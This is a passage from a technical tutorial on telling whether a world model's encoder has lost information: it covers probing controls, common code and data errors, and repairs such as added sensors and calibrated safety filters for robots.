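Whether encoder seeds matter depends on the claim. For a claim about one released encoder, its weights are fixed and there is nothing to repeat. For a claim about a training method, the number of independent results is the number of encoders. Suppose five encoders, each with ten probe seeds, give these average gaps between B and C:

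0.15, 0.18, 0.11, 0.02, 0.19

The mean gap is 0.13 with a standard error of 0.031, and the 95% interval for five results runs from about 0.04 to 0.22. Treating the 50 probes as independent would shrink the interval to roughly 0.11 to 0.15 and hide that one encoder showed almost no gap. Recovery also varied among LeJEPA's encoders with 32 outputs, with a standard deviation of 0.06 across five seeds, compared with at most 0.01 for those with 16 outputs or fewer.

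## Data and design errors that look like encoder loss

Runs A to E can separate faults in the observation, the encoder and the probe only if each score measures what the experimenter intends. Some ordinary mistakes in code or data produce a high score from the observation and a low one from the latent, just as a real loss would, while others hide a loss that did occur.

### Wrong layer, wrong mode, wrong weights

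Many encoders have extra layers used only for training, such as a head that reconstructs masked parts of the input. Many also use dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training and should be turned off afterwards. A probe gets a degraded copy of the latent if its input comes from the head, or from the encoder with dropout on.

*Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes* (Johny and Sankoorikal, 2026) reports both faults in published code for detecting epileptic seizures. CHB-MIT is a public collection of EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp. Dani and Liebe had retrained the last block of two pretrained encoders, BIOT and CBraMod, on unlabelled recordings. They reported that this raised a probe's ROC-AUC by 36.2 points for BIOT and 29.5 for CBraMod. ROC-AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random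 seizure window above a random other window, so guessing scores 50 and a perfect classifier scores 100.

The released CBraMod probe read the reconstruction head with dropout on. Johny and Sankoorikal tried all four combinations with linear probes:

| Layer read | Dropout | Pretrained encoder | After adaptation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder output | Off | 92.00 | 92.02 | 0.01 |
| Encoder output | On | 87.12 | 87.53 | 0.40 |
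| Reconstruction head | Off | 83.29 | 85.35 | 2.06 |
| Reconstruction head | On | 65.36 | 74.04 | 8.67 |

The pretrained encoder is the same in every row, but its score varies by almost 27 points. Dropout alone lowers the score by about 5 points and the head alone by about 9, so the two faults together lower it by much more than the sum of their separate effects. The head shrinks some directions almost to nothing, and dropout adds noise 2.8 times as large as the head's normal variation between windows. Adaptation also retrained the head, which may be why most of the gain appeared there.

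Another fault in the code was that it loaded the pretrained weights before adaptation only if the user filled in a setting missing from every supplied configuration file. By default, it therefore compared a pretrained encoder without adaptation to a random encoder with adaptation. On this test set, a probe on random BIOT weights scored 90.1 and one on pretrained BIOT scored 55.0, so the change to random weights looked like a large benefit from adaptation. With pretrained weights in both arms, BIOT's gain from adaptation was −0.6 points (95% interval −3.8 to 2.6). Johny and Sankoorikal could not verify which settings had produced the published figures, and no configuration they ran reproduced the whole published table.

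The 35-point advantage of random weights was measured on only two test patients, so it is weak evidence that pretraining destroys information about seizures. When the researchers rotated the held-out patients through five groups, the corresponding advantage of the adapted random encoder over the adapted pretrained one fell from 35.8 points to 0.2.

Undertrained probes caused further false gains. On Siena, a second EEG dataset with 14 patients, adaptation seemed to improve BIOT by 9.2 points under a fixed training recipe, but adapting the encoder on random noise instead of EEG also raised its score by 7.6 points. Tuning the probes equally for every encoder, with 30 settings and up to 500 passes through the data, raised the unadapted encoder's score from 51.3 to 73.6 and shrank the gain from adaptation to 1.7 points.

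Across 18 related comparisons with tuned probes, the effect of adaptation ranged from −1.1 to 5.7 points. Twelve effects were equivalent to zero within a margin of 3 points, and the other six were inconclusive. No positive effect was clearly different from zero once the researchers allowed for overlap between training sets. Small benefits are still possible, but these results don't support gains as large as those first reported.

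A scoring error can also look like encoder loss. In one test, the released code rounded many of a classifier's probabilities to identical values, which gave a ROC-AUC of 0.50. Scoring the same outputs before rounding gave 0.96.

To check the mode, the experimenter can pass one observation through the encoder twice. With dropout off, a deterministic encoder gives the same latent both times. To check the layer, the experimenter can compare the saved latents with those that the planner or another later component receives.

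Checking the encoder's loss on its original training task can detect wrong weights. CBraMod's loss started at 0.029 with pretrained weights and 64.6 with random ones. This check didn't work for BIOT, whose loss was about the same with either set of weights (0.99 and 0.98) because its saved file lacks the prediction head. Johny and Sankoorikal instead checked BIOT by fine-tuning it on the labels, which gave a ROC-AUC of 87.53, compared with the published 87.52.

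### Correlated targets

A probe can predict a quantity that the encoder dropped from one that it kept. Suppose a controller moves the cart so that the pole's angle and angular velocity have a correlation of 0.9. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder receives three frames that show both exactly, but its latent holds only the angle. We can write

velocity = 0.9 × angle + e

where e is uncorrelated with the angle and has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A linear probe on the latent predicts 0.9 times the angle and reaches an R² of 0.81. The experimenter could easily conclude that the encoder kept most of the velocity, although it kept only the angle.

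The score of 0.81 is correct for these episodes, but it depends on the controller. If a new controller makes the two quantities independent, the old probe's squared error becomes 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, so its R² is −0.81, while a retrained probe gets an R² of 0.

The experimenter can check for this by predicting the target from the true values of the other known quantities. If the angle alone gives 0.81, a score of 0.81 from the latent is no evidence that the latent holds anything about velocity beyond what the angle predicts. The experimenter can then use e as the target, estimating the 0.9 on training episodes only. In this example, the latent scores 0 on e and the observation scores 1. A simulator allows a cleaner test because it can draw angles and velocities independently.

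Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, studied artificial encoders that kept some factors exactly and dropped the others. The average R² was about equal to the fraction of factors kept when the factors were independent, but higher when they were correlated, because the probe partly predicted the dropped factors from the kept ones.

Dependence between factors can also make an encoder seem to have lost information it kept. In an electrical circuit, voltage is current times resistance, so a latent that holds current and resistance has lost nothing about voltage, but the probe has to learn to multiply them. Joshi and colleagues found that when a dropped factor was the cube of one kept factor, their non-linear probe recovered it and the score stayed near 1. When the dropped factor depended jointly on two kept factors, the probe failed to capture the relationship and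 the score fell. They conclude that no current metric detects this kind of redundancy. A stronger probe might still recover the voltage from the latent.

### Time and set identity

Many targets drift during an episode, so a probe can score well by estimating how far into the episode a frame occurs. Suppose a real pole swings freely and loses energy while a lamp in the room slowly dims. Elapsed time explains 0.75 of the variance in the pole's energy, and differences between episodes explain the other 0.25. The reduced observation U comes from principal component analysis and contains only the room's brightness, which gives the time exactly. The latent Z contains no information about the lamp's brightness itself, only the pole's energy plus independent noise of variance 0.67.

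U holds no information about the pole itself, but a linear probe gets an R² of 0.75 from U and 0.60 from Z, which makes it look as if the encoder lost something that U kept. When the experimenter subtracts the average energy at each time from the target, the scores fall to 0 from U and 0.15 from Z.

In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) removed time in this way from probes of simulated two-dimensional fluid flow, where many quantities decay. The simulations started from either separate vortices or random fields, so Modgil fitted a time trend for each kind of start, using only training data. A latent that encoded only the age of a flow then got no credit.

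An untrained copy of the encoder served as another control. For the logarithm of enstrophy, a measure of the total swirling motion, R² was 0.93 with a trained predictive encoder and 0.73 with the untrained one. For the share of the area dominated by vortices, the scores were 0.51 and 0.46. Much of what the probes read was therefore available without training the encoder. An encoder trained only on single frames did better than the predictive encoder on both quantities, so the predictive encoder's gain over the untrained copy is poor evidence that learning to predict the flow made them readable.

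Differences between recording sessions cause a similar problem. If most frames of overheated wax come from afternoon sessions, a probe can predict the safety label from the daylight. An encoder that ignores daylight will then seem to have lost the label.

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) controls for such cues when testing whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. A probe on the model's activations has to distinguish suspect questions from ones the model is unlikely to have seen, but the two sets may also differ in topic or style. Braun therefore trains the same kind of probe on features that have nothing to do with memorisation, such as text length, punctuation, short character sequences and likelihoods from an unrelated model, and requires the activation probe to beat this surface classifier. For the wax, the surface features could be brightness, average colour,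 camera position and time of day.

The surface classifier's capacity matters too. Braun simulated cases where the model had memorised nothing and changed only the number of surface features:

| Surface features | Surface classifier's balanced accuracy | False alarms from the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.609 | 53% |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 99% |

A bigger surface classifier was harder to train, and that alone made the activations outperform it more often. So the experimenter should reduce the surface features to d coordinates, as with Z and U.

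Subtracting the surface score from both B and C leaves the gap between them unchanged. To remove the cue from the gap, the experimenter has to either balance the data (for example, by using equal numbers of safe and unsafe frames from each session) or subtract the surface prediction from a numerical target.

Subtracting a control also adds the control's own uncertainty. In Braun's audits of real models, the estimated correction varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the test statistic did under the null hypothesis. Accounting for this raised the p-value of the only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

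### Splits and leaks

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. If the experimenter holds out a random 20% of frames, about 96% of the test frames have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A flexible network can match a test frame to its neighbour and output the neighbour's label. This helps most when the input is the full observation, which contains more incidental detail than a short latent.

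Suppose the friction in the cart's wheels changes from episode to episode but doesn't visibly affect the frames, and the lighting also differs slightly between episodes. A network trained on full images can identify each episode by its lighting and recall its friction. If the encoder discards the lighting, A is high and D is low, which looks like strong evidence that the encoder lost the friction. When the data is split so that no episode appears in both the training set and the test set, A falls to about zero.

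Sometimes the data has to be split by a unit larger than an episode. Johny and Sankoorikal examined a CHB-MIT protocol, shared by at least 14 papers, that puts one recording case in training and another from the same person in validation. A probe tuned on that validation set may benefit from recognising the person. The protocol also adds overlapping windows around each seizure, which make up 206 of the 252 positive test windows. These don't cross the split, but they make the test set look much larger than it is. Modgil split the fluid data by simulation run and compared random seeds and digital fingerprints of the starting fields to check that later datasets didn't repeat earlier runs.

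Preprocessing can leak test labels even when the split is right. Suppose an experimenter makes U by choosing the 32 pixel values that correlate best with the target across 1,000 examples, including the test examples. Even if all 12,288 values were independent of each other and of the target, a linear probe on the chosen 32 would have a test R² of roughly 0.2. A latent chosen without labels would score about zero, so the experimenter would report that the encoder had lost information about the target when the pixels contained none.

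Experimenters can find these faults with a shuffled-target control, but the result depends on what they shuffle and when. Each row below assumes that they rerun every later step on the shuffled targets.

| Shuffle | Split | A score clearly above zero suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Individual frames | By episode | Test targets leaked into preprocessing or training |
| Whole episodes' targets, in their original time order | By frame | The probe recognises neighbouring frames |
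| Whole episodes' targets, in their original time order | By episode | The probe reads elapsed time |

Shuffling labels frame by frame doesn't detect the neighbour problem, because neighbouring frames then get unrelated labels. Shuffling after the pixel selection also misses the leak in the selection, so Braun reruns the whole pipeline on random labels. Braun notes that a positive result usually indicates a problem in the standardisation or the construction of the folds.

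Some measures score far above zero even when there is no real information. Joshi and colleagues tested MCC, which matches each factor to its own coordinate and averages the correlations. On pure noise with half as many coordinates as examples, MCC reached 0.83, while R² on test data stayed near zero.

### Unequal inputs

Past frames or actions that reach only the encoder can hide encoder loss. Giving run A the original video while the encoder receives smaller images causes the opposite error, because details lost in resizing then count as encoder loss. The experimenter can avoid both errors by saving the exact array that enters the encoder, along with any memory or past actions, and computing U and A's input from the saved data.

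Where normalisation happens also matters. In Modgil's early trials, some normalisation layers inside the encoder cut the R² for a flow's log energy to 0.01–0.02. Those trials can't be reproduced from the published files, but the mechanism is simple, because the layers removed the overall scale of each input. If the data loader had done the same normalisation, the energy would have been absent from the observation, and an experimenter who computed U from the raw files would have wrongly blamed the encoder.

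Timing needs the same care, because a latent from a later step may already include the answer. Braun reads a language model's activations before the answer to a question appears. Activations computed after it could reflect how well the model answers, which memorising the question would change. Similarly, a probe meant to test whether a world model predicts a collision should read the predicted latent, before the encoder receives the frame that shows the collision.

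### Noisy labels

Noise in the test labels lowers every score and can make information seem absent. Suppose the labels are sensor readings of velocity, where the true velocity and the sensor's independent noise each have variance 1. Even a perfect predictor of the velocity explains only half the variance of the readings. Scores of A = 0.90 and D = 0.55 on clean labels would fall to 0.45 and about 0.28. The observation would seem to hold less information, and the apparent loss would fall from 0.35 to about 0.18.

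The same level of label noise does less harm in a large training set, because the errors average out. When there are few labels, it also increases the number of labels needed.

A second sensor with independent noise of the same size makes the problem measurable. The correlation between the two sensors' readings is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, which is also the highest expected R² for predicting either sensor from the observation. Dividing the scores by 0.5 restores them to 0.90 and 0.55. This works only if the sensors' errors are independent of each other and of the observation, so a small, carefully labelled test set is safer.

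Systematic errors don't average out. The CHB-MIT protocol marks a regular 10-second window as positive only if a seizure starts or ends inside it, so a window entirely within a seizure is negative. This rule gave negative labels to 70 of the 114 regular test windows that contained seizure activity (61%). It may be meant for detecting seizure boundaries, but it penalises a probe that correctly recognises continuous seizure activity. After Johny and Sankoorikal retrained the probes on corrected labels, the adapted random BIOT encoder still led the adapted pretrained one by 30.9 points on the two test patients, so the faulty labels did not explain everything.

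### Data the encoder never saw

If the probing data come only from new conditions, such as different lighting or higher speeds, a low score doesn't show that the encoder drops the pole's velocity in general. The comparison is also unfair if the experimenter fits PCA on the new data but the encoder wasn't trained on any of it. Comparing a PCA fitted on the encoder's training observations with one fitted on the new observations shows how much U gains from fitting PCA to the new data.

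Modgil's training data left out a band of Reynolds numbers, which describe how turbulent a flow can become. Probe errors in that band were 0.71 to 1.46 times those in neighbouring bands, so no model's error rose sharply there. The test was fairly mild, because the training data included flows with Reynolds numbers above and below the band.

Differences in scale are easy to overlook. BIOT's pretraining divided each EEG channel by its own 95th percentile, but the released CHB-MIT code divided every channel by 100. Restoring the original scaling lowered the unadapted encoder's score under the fixed probe recipe, but those probes were undertrained, so the drop doesn't show that the mismatch was harmless. On the original test patients, tuning the probes raised the scores of all the encoders with restored scaling from below 42 to above 72. The experimenter should therefore tune the probes again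 after correcting the encoder's input.

### Checklist before reporting a loss

- Confirm the weights, layer and evaluation mode, and compare the saved latents with those the later component receives.
- Compute Z, U and run A's input from the same saved frames, actions and memory, at the same resolution and time step.
- Split by episode, or by person or recording session if episodes share one.
- Fit scaling, feature selection, PCA and trend removal on training data only.
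- Run the whole pipeline on shuffled targets, once by frame and once by episode.
- Predict the target from elapsed time, from surface features and from the other known quantities.
- Check a sample of labels by hand or with a second sensor.
- Test on episodes like those the encoder trained on as well as on new ones.

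## Choosing a repair from the diagnosis

Each part of a probe's error has its own repair. The last column below shows which score should rise if the repair worked, using the letters of the five runs.

| Cause | Repair | Score that should rise |
|---|---|---|
| Absent information | Another sensor or more frames, or else more caution in use | A, the strong network on the observation |
| Lost information | A changed training objective, a larger latent or a second encoder | D, the strong probe on the latent |
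| Unreadable information | A stronger readout | The readout's own score, while D stays the same |
| Too few labels | More labels | C, the matched probe on the latent |

The last two repairs don't change the encoder, so they are worth trying first. *LeWorldModel* probes the latents of DINO-WM, a world model built on a frozen, pretrained image encoder, in a task called TwoRoom, where a dot moves between two rooms through a door. A linear probe's estimates of the dot's position had a correlation of 0.82 with the true position, and a small neural network's had a correlation of 0.999. A later component that needs the position should therefore read the latent through a small network, and there is no need to retrain the encoder.

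### Adding the missing sensor

In the wax task of Kim and colleagues, the robot's ordinary controller holds the pan on the hotplate. A safety filter checks each action and, if it predicts overheating, hands control to a learned fallback policy, which should lift the pan. The researchers trained one filter on a world model with colour images and another on one with both colour and infrared images, then ran each 20 times. The colour-only filter failed to prevent overheating in 85% of trials, while the filter with infrared always lifted the pan.

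The colour-only filter intervened, on average before the wax had overheated, but its fallback policy usually left the pan where it was. In one example, its world model wrongly predicted that the wax would still overheat if the pan was lifted. If lifting looked no safer than waiting in the model's predictions, the policy had little chance to learn to lift the pan.

### Infrared in training only

A second camera on every robot may be too expensive, so Kim and colleagues also tested a filter built on the world model they had trained to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones. With this filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

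To see how this can help, let T be the wax's infrared brightness, X the colour observation, Z the latent computed from it, and m(X) the average of T given X. For any decoder f,

E[(T − f(Z))²] = E[(T − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(Z))²]

The first term is the absent part, and no training can reduce it. The second is what the encoder and decoder add. Suppose T has variance 1 and visible melting explains 0.3 of it. An encoder that ignores the melting has a loss of 1.0, and one that keeps it can reach 0.7, so training on infrared pushes the encoder to keep it. If the colour observation holds nothing about T, m(X) is a constant and so is the best output. The lowest possible loss is then 1.0 whatever the encoder keeps, and training on infrared can't help it distinguish a hot pan from a cool one.

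It could still teach the world model that lifting a pan tends to cool it, a rule that a policy can use without estimating the temperature. This may be much of what happened here, since the estimated information about the safety label didn't rise, although predictions of safety 16 steps ahead improved. Their F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, rose from 0.899 to 0.943, compared with 0.986 for the model that received infrared. Kim and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate the effect of a better latent from that of better predictions of what actions do.

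The trial is also lenient, because a filter that lifted the pan immediately every time would score 100%. The brightness at which each filter intervened is more informative. The filter with an infrared camera intervened at an average of 0.695, just below the unsafe threshold of 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.073. The filter with infrared only in training intervened at an average of 0.522, with a standard deviation of 0.208. If brightness is linear in temperature over the camera's range, these averages are about 71°C and 67°C. The filter without infrared at run time therefore prevents overheating but often stops heating the wax too early.

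### Calibrating for caution

When nobody can add the missing information, the remaining option is to act more cautiously. Kim and colleagues tested this on a robot that tilts an opaque bottle, which may be empty or full of rice. An image shows a spill clearly after it happens, but not whether the bottle is full. Before each movement, a world model predicts the probability of a spill, and a shield blocks the movement if that probability is too high. In 50 trials with a full bottle and no shield, the colour-only model gave a probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also received touch-sensor data did so only once.

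They used conformal calibration to set the shield's threshold. They sorted the predicted probabilities for the 50 movements that had caused spills and took the sixth lowest as the threshold. If a new spill comes from the same conditions, its predicted probability is equally likely to take any of the 51 places among the old ones, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 6/51, or about 12%. The threshold was 0.02 for the colour-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

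| Bottle | Colour only: robot pours | Colour and touch: robot pours |
|---|---|---|
| Full (50 trials) | 14% | 14% |
| Empty (50 trials) | 18% | 60% |

Both shields are about equally safe, but the colour-only shield achieves this by blocking 82% of the harmless pours, because it can hardly distinguish an empty bottle from a full one. Calibration can bound the accident rate with any latent, but when the latent lacks the needed information, the shield refuses more safe actions.

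### Measuring the cost with cells

Mootz and colleagues measure how cautious a filter must be when it relies on a latent. They group similar latents into clusters, since continuous latents rarely match exactly, and group similar actions into bins. Each pairing of a cluster with a bin is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe recorded actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

Consider filters that make one decision per cell. The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter must refuse if it is to accept no unsafe action in the data. The proof has two steps:

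1. Let cell j contain a_j safe actions and b_j unsafe ones. To accept no unsafe action, the filter must refuse every cell in which b_j is at least 1. It then refuses all the safe actions in those cells too, and their share of all safe actions is the overlap.
2. A filter that refuses exactly those cells accepts no unsafe action and refuses no other safe ones, so it attains the minimum.

For example, suppose three cells contain 50 safe actions and no unsafe ones, 30 safe and 1 unsafe, and 20 safe and 9 unsafe. The overlap is 50%, and a single unsafe action accounts for 30 of those percentage points. The overlap therefore depends on the size of the cells as well as on the latent. A trained classifier can also make different decisions about actions in the same cell, so the minimum doesn't apply to it.

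### Three places to use safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. A block stands in one of seven places. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, but only the images show the block. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

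The first design trains a classifier on the planner's latent and leaves the world model unchanged. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's own training. The third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels and places it beside the unchanged world model. The researchers calibrated every filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

They also built 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differ only in where the block is, and the same action is safe in one and unsafe in the other.

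| Measure | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs the filter tells apart | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the danger | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| Reachable goals reached | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
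| Episodes ending at a wall | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Episodes ending at the block | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of episodes ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The separate encoder prevented most of these contacts without reducing the number of goals reached.

The scene pairs give the clearest diagnosis. The separate encoder receives the same images as the world model and distinguishes the two scenes in most pairs, so the images show the block, but the world model's encoder has kept only a trace of it. The two latents in a pair differ by about 0.00001 of the typical distance between pairs, and ordinary rounding or prediction error would erase a difference that small.

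The calibrated limit of 2% hides this loss because it covers all unsafe actions together. The filter on the planner's latent meets the limit while accepting 15% of the unsafe actions that the block causes. The limit also applies to the random actions in the recorded data, and a planner may propose quite different ones.

Some of the separate encoder's advantage comes from readability. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same type of classifier the full simulator state, including the block's position, it refused 25.9% of the safe actions, compared with 16.1% when it was given the safety latent. The safety latent can't contain more relevant information than the full state, so its information must be easier to learn from.

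The three designs differ in architecture as well as in their use of labels. The safety encoder is a convolutional network with 20 outputs, while the other two are transformers with 192. This matters less for the scene pairs, where the difference is too small for any ordinary classifier to use, but it could affect the overlap and the refusals. The jointly trained latent comes from a single training run with one weight on the label loss, and a heavier weight might have kept more of the block. The results support using a second encoder in this maze, but they are weaker evidence that joint training fails in general.

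### What a training objective lets an encoder drop

Changing the training objective is a more thorough repair, but the new objective may have gaps of its own. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, call a latent sufficient if two states can share it only when every action has the same long-run value in both. A standard learning algorithm can then find the best policy from the latent alone. They analysed three objectives, where Z_t is the latent and A_t the action at time t:

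Forward: I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)

State-only: I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t)

Inverse: I(A_t; Z_{t+k} | Z_t)

Every latent that maximises the forward objective is provably sufficient for any reward. Such a latent retains everything predictable, including much that a task doesn't need. The proof assumes perfect optimisation, data that cover every state, and an input that already contains the full state.

The state-only objective can let an encoder merge two states that lead to the same places when actions are random. Suppose a car must turn left at one junction and right at another, and its training data contain random turns. If both junctions lead to the same two places, a latent that merges them still maximises the objective, but the car can't tell which way to turn. In a four-state example of this kind, planning on the merged latent achieved half the best possible return.

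The inverse objective requires the latent to hold only enough information to identify the action the agent took. Rakelly (2022) gives the example of a car at a traffic light. The car's movement reveals whether it stopped or went, so the latent can omit the light's colour. Requiring the latent to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't solve the problem, because the reward for obeying the light comes only after the action.

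Rakelly tested this in a game where a paddle catches falling fruit. The player can't affect the fruit's position. A decoder recovered that position well from a latent trained on the forward objective, but poorly from one trained on the inverse objective. Agents trained on the inverse latent also learned more slowly and scored lower.

As with the traffic light, no action affects the block in the maze. The planner's latent came from an encoder trained to predict its own next latent and to recover the actions between two latents. The actions can usually be recovered from the ball's movement, and leaving out a motionless block makes the next latent no harder to predict. The true forward objective would have rewarded keeping the block, because a block that stays in one of seven places adds as much as log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, to the information one latent carries about the next. Low prediction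 error is therefore a weaker requirement than high forward information.

Prediction losses can also miss unstable modes, the directions in which small deviations grow, such as the tilt of an upright pole. Mootz and colleagues cite a finding that an encoder can minimise the next-latent loss while discarding all of these modes. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) adds the action-recovery loss to prevent this. That makes sense for a pole that the cart can push, but the maze shows that the loss doesn't protect things the agent can't move. If the probes show that a particular target is missing, adding a term for that target is a more direct repair.

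### Does better decoding improve behaviour?

The best evidence that probing scores predict policy success comes from Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*. They took nine pretrained image encoders and trained linear layers to predict the full state of simulated robot scenes, including the objects' positions, shapes and materials and the robot's joint angles. They then trained robot policies on the same encoders. Across four sets of tasks, the correlation between probing score and policy success ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 and averaged 0.75. The best alternative predictor, a policy trained on five demonstrations per task, had an average correlation of 0.35. The simulated probing scores also correlated strongly with success on a real robot arm, which they tested with five of the encoders.

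With nine encoders, any single correlation is imprecise. The correlation of 0.76 on one set of household tasks has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95. Better encoders may also be better in ways that the probe doesn't measure. An experiment by Dong and colleagues partly answers this objection. When they added state prediction to the training of five encoders and their policies, success rates rose for all five, by 3 to 7 percentage points.

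In TwoRoom, linear probes recovered the dot's position equally well from the latents of LeWorldModel and of PLDM, an earlier world model (the correlation was 0.996 for both), yet LeWorldModel planned worse. *LeWorldModel* suggests that the dynamics model or the planner is responsible, and that forcing the latents of such a simple environment into a high-dimensional Gaussian shape may have left them less structured.

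*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a reproduction of that model, which reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. It concludes that closing the gap requires nothing more from the model, because the latent already encodes the information the planner fails to use. One plausible explanation is that the planner chooses actions that bring the predicted latent close to the goal's latent. If the latent represents position almost linearly, a point just across the wall from the goal is close in latent space, even though the dot would have to go around through the door.

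*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) provides the clearest comparison, testing variants of LeWorldModel on the block-pushing task PushT. In four variants, linear probes for the state had an R² of 0.89 or 0.90, but planning success ranged from 49% to 93%. A fifth variant, whose latents had collapsed, had an R² far below zero and succeeded in 2% of trials.

These findings are compatible. Dong and colleagues compared very different encoders and trained a new policy on each, so the policy could learn to use whatever the encoder provided. The four PushT variants all held the state about equally well, so the probe had almost no differences to detect, and a planner that measures distances between latents can't adapt to an awkward arrangement of them. Poor decoding of something the task requires is good evidence that the policy or planner will perform poorly, but once decoding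 is good, small improvements in it are little help in predicting behaviour.

Prediction error is no substitute for the diagnosis. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) found no correlation between prediction error and success on TwoRoom and PushT. In one training run, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 90% of trials, while another reached 98%. *ATM* (2026) reports that planning across three tasks depended more closely on how well one can identify the action from two successive latents than on prediction error. In the four PushT variants, the R² for actions rose roughly with success, but only from 0.86 to 0.89, too narrow a range to choose a model by.

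Menlo's *Why Didn't a Better Encoder Produce a Better Robot Policy?* reports a similar disappointment. Menlo's robotics team improved its encoder until probes did as well on the latent as on raw image patches. On the team's cleanest benchmark, a policy using ordinary vision succeeded about 90% of the time. The success rate was about 85% when the policy also received the latent from a simpler encoder, and about 54% when the added latent came from a more elaborate encoder that also took the robot's own state into account. A policy that received the latent instead of the images never succeeded. Menlo concludes that frozen encoders help little when a robot learns by imitating plentiful demonstrations, but it gives no trial counts.

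A comment after the report suggests that the drop to 54% may be a tuning problem, because the new latent has different statistics and the policy's learning rate and input scaling may no longer suit it. It proposes training two small linear probes to predict the expert's action, one from the latent and one from the raw patches. If the latent probe does much worse, the encoder has dropped something that control needs. If the two perform equally well, the problem is how the policy uses the latent. This is a matched comparison with the action as its target, so the team should first reduce the patches to the latent's size, and confirm any gap with a stronger probe before attributing it to the encoder.
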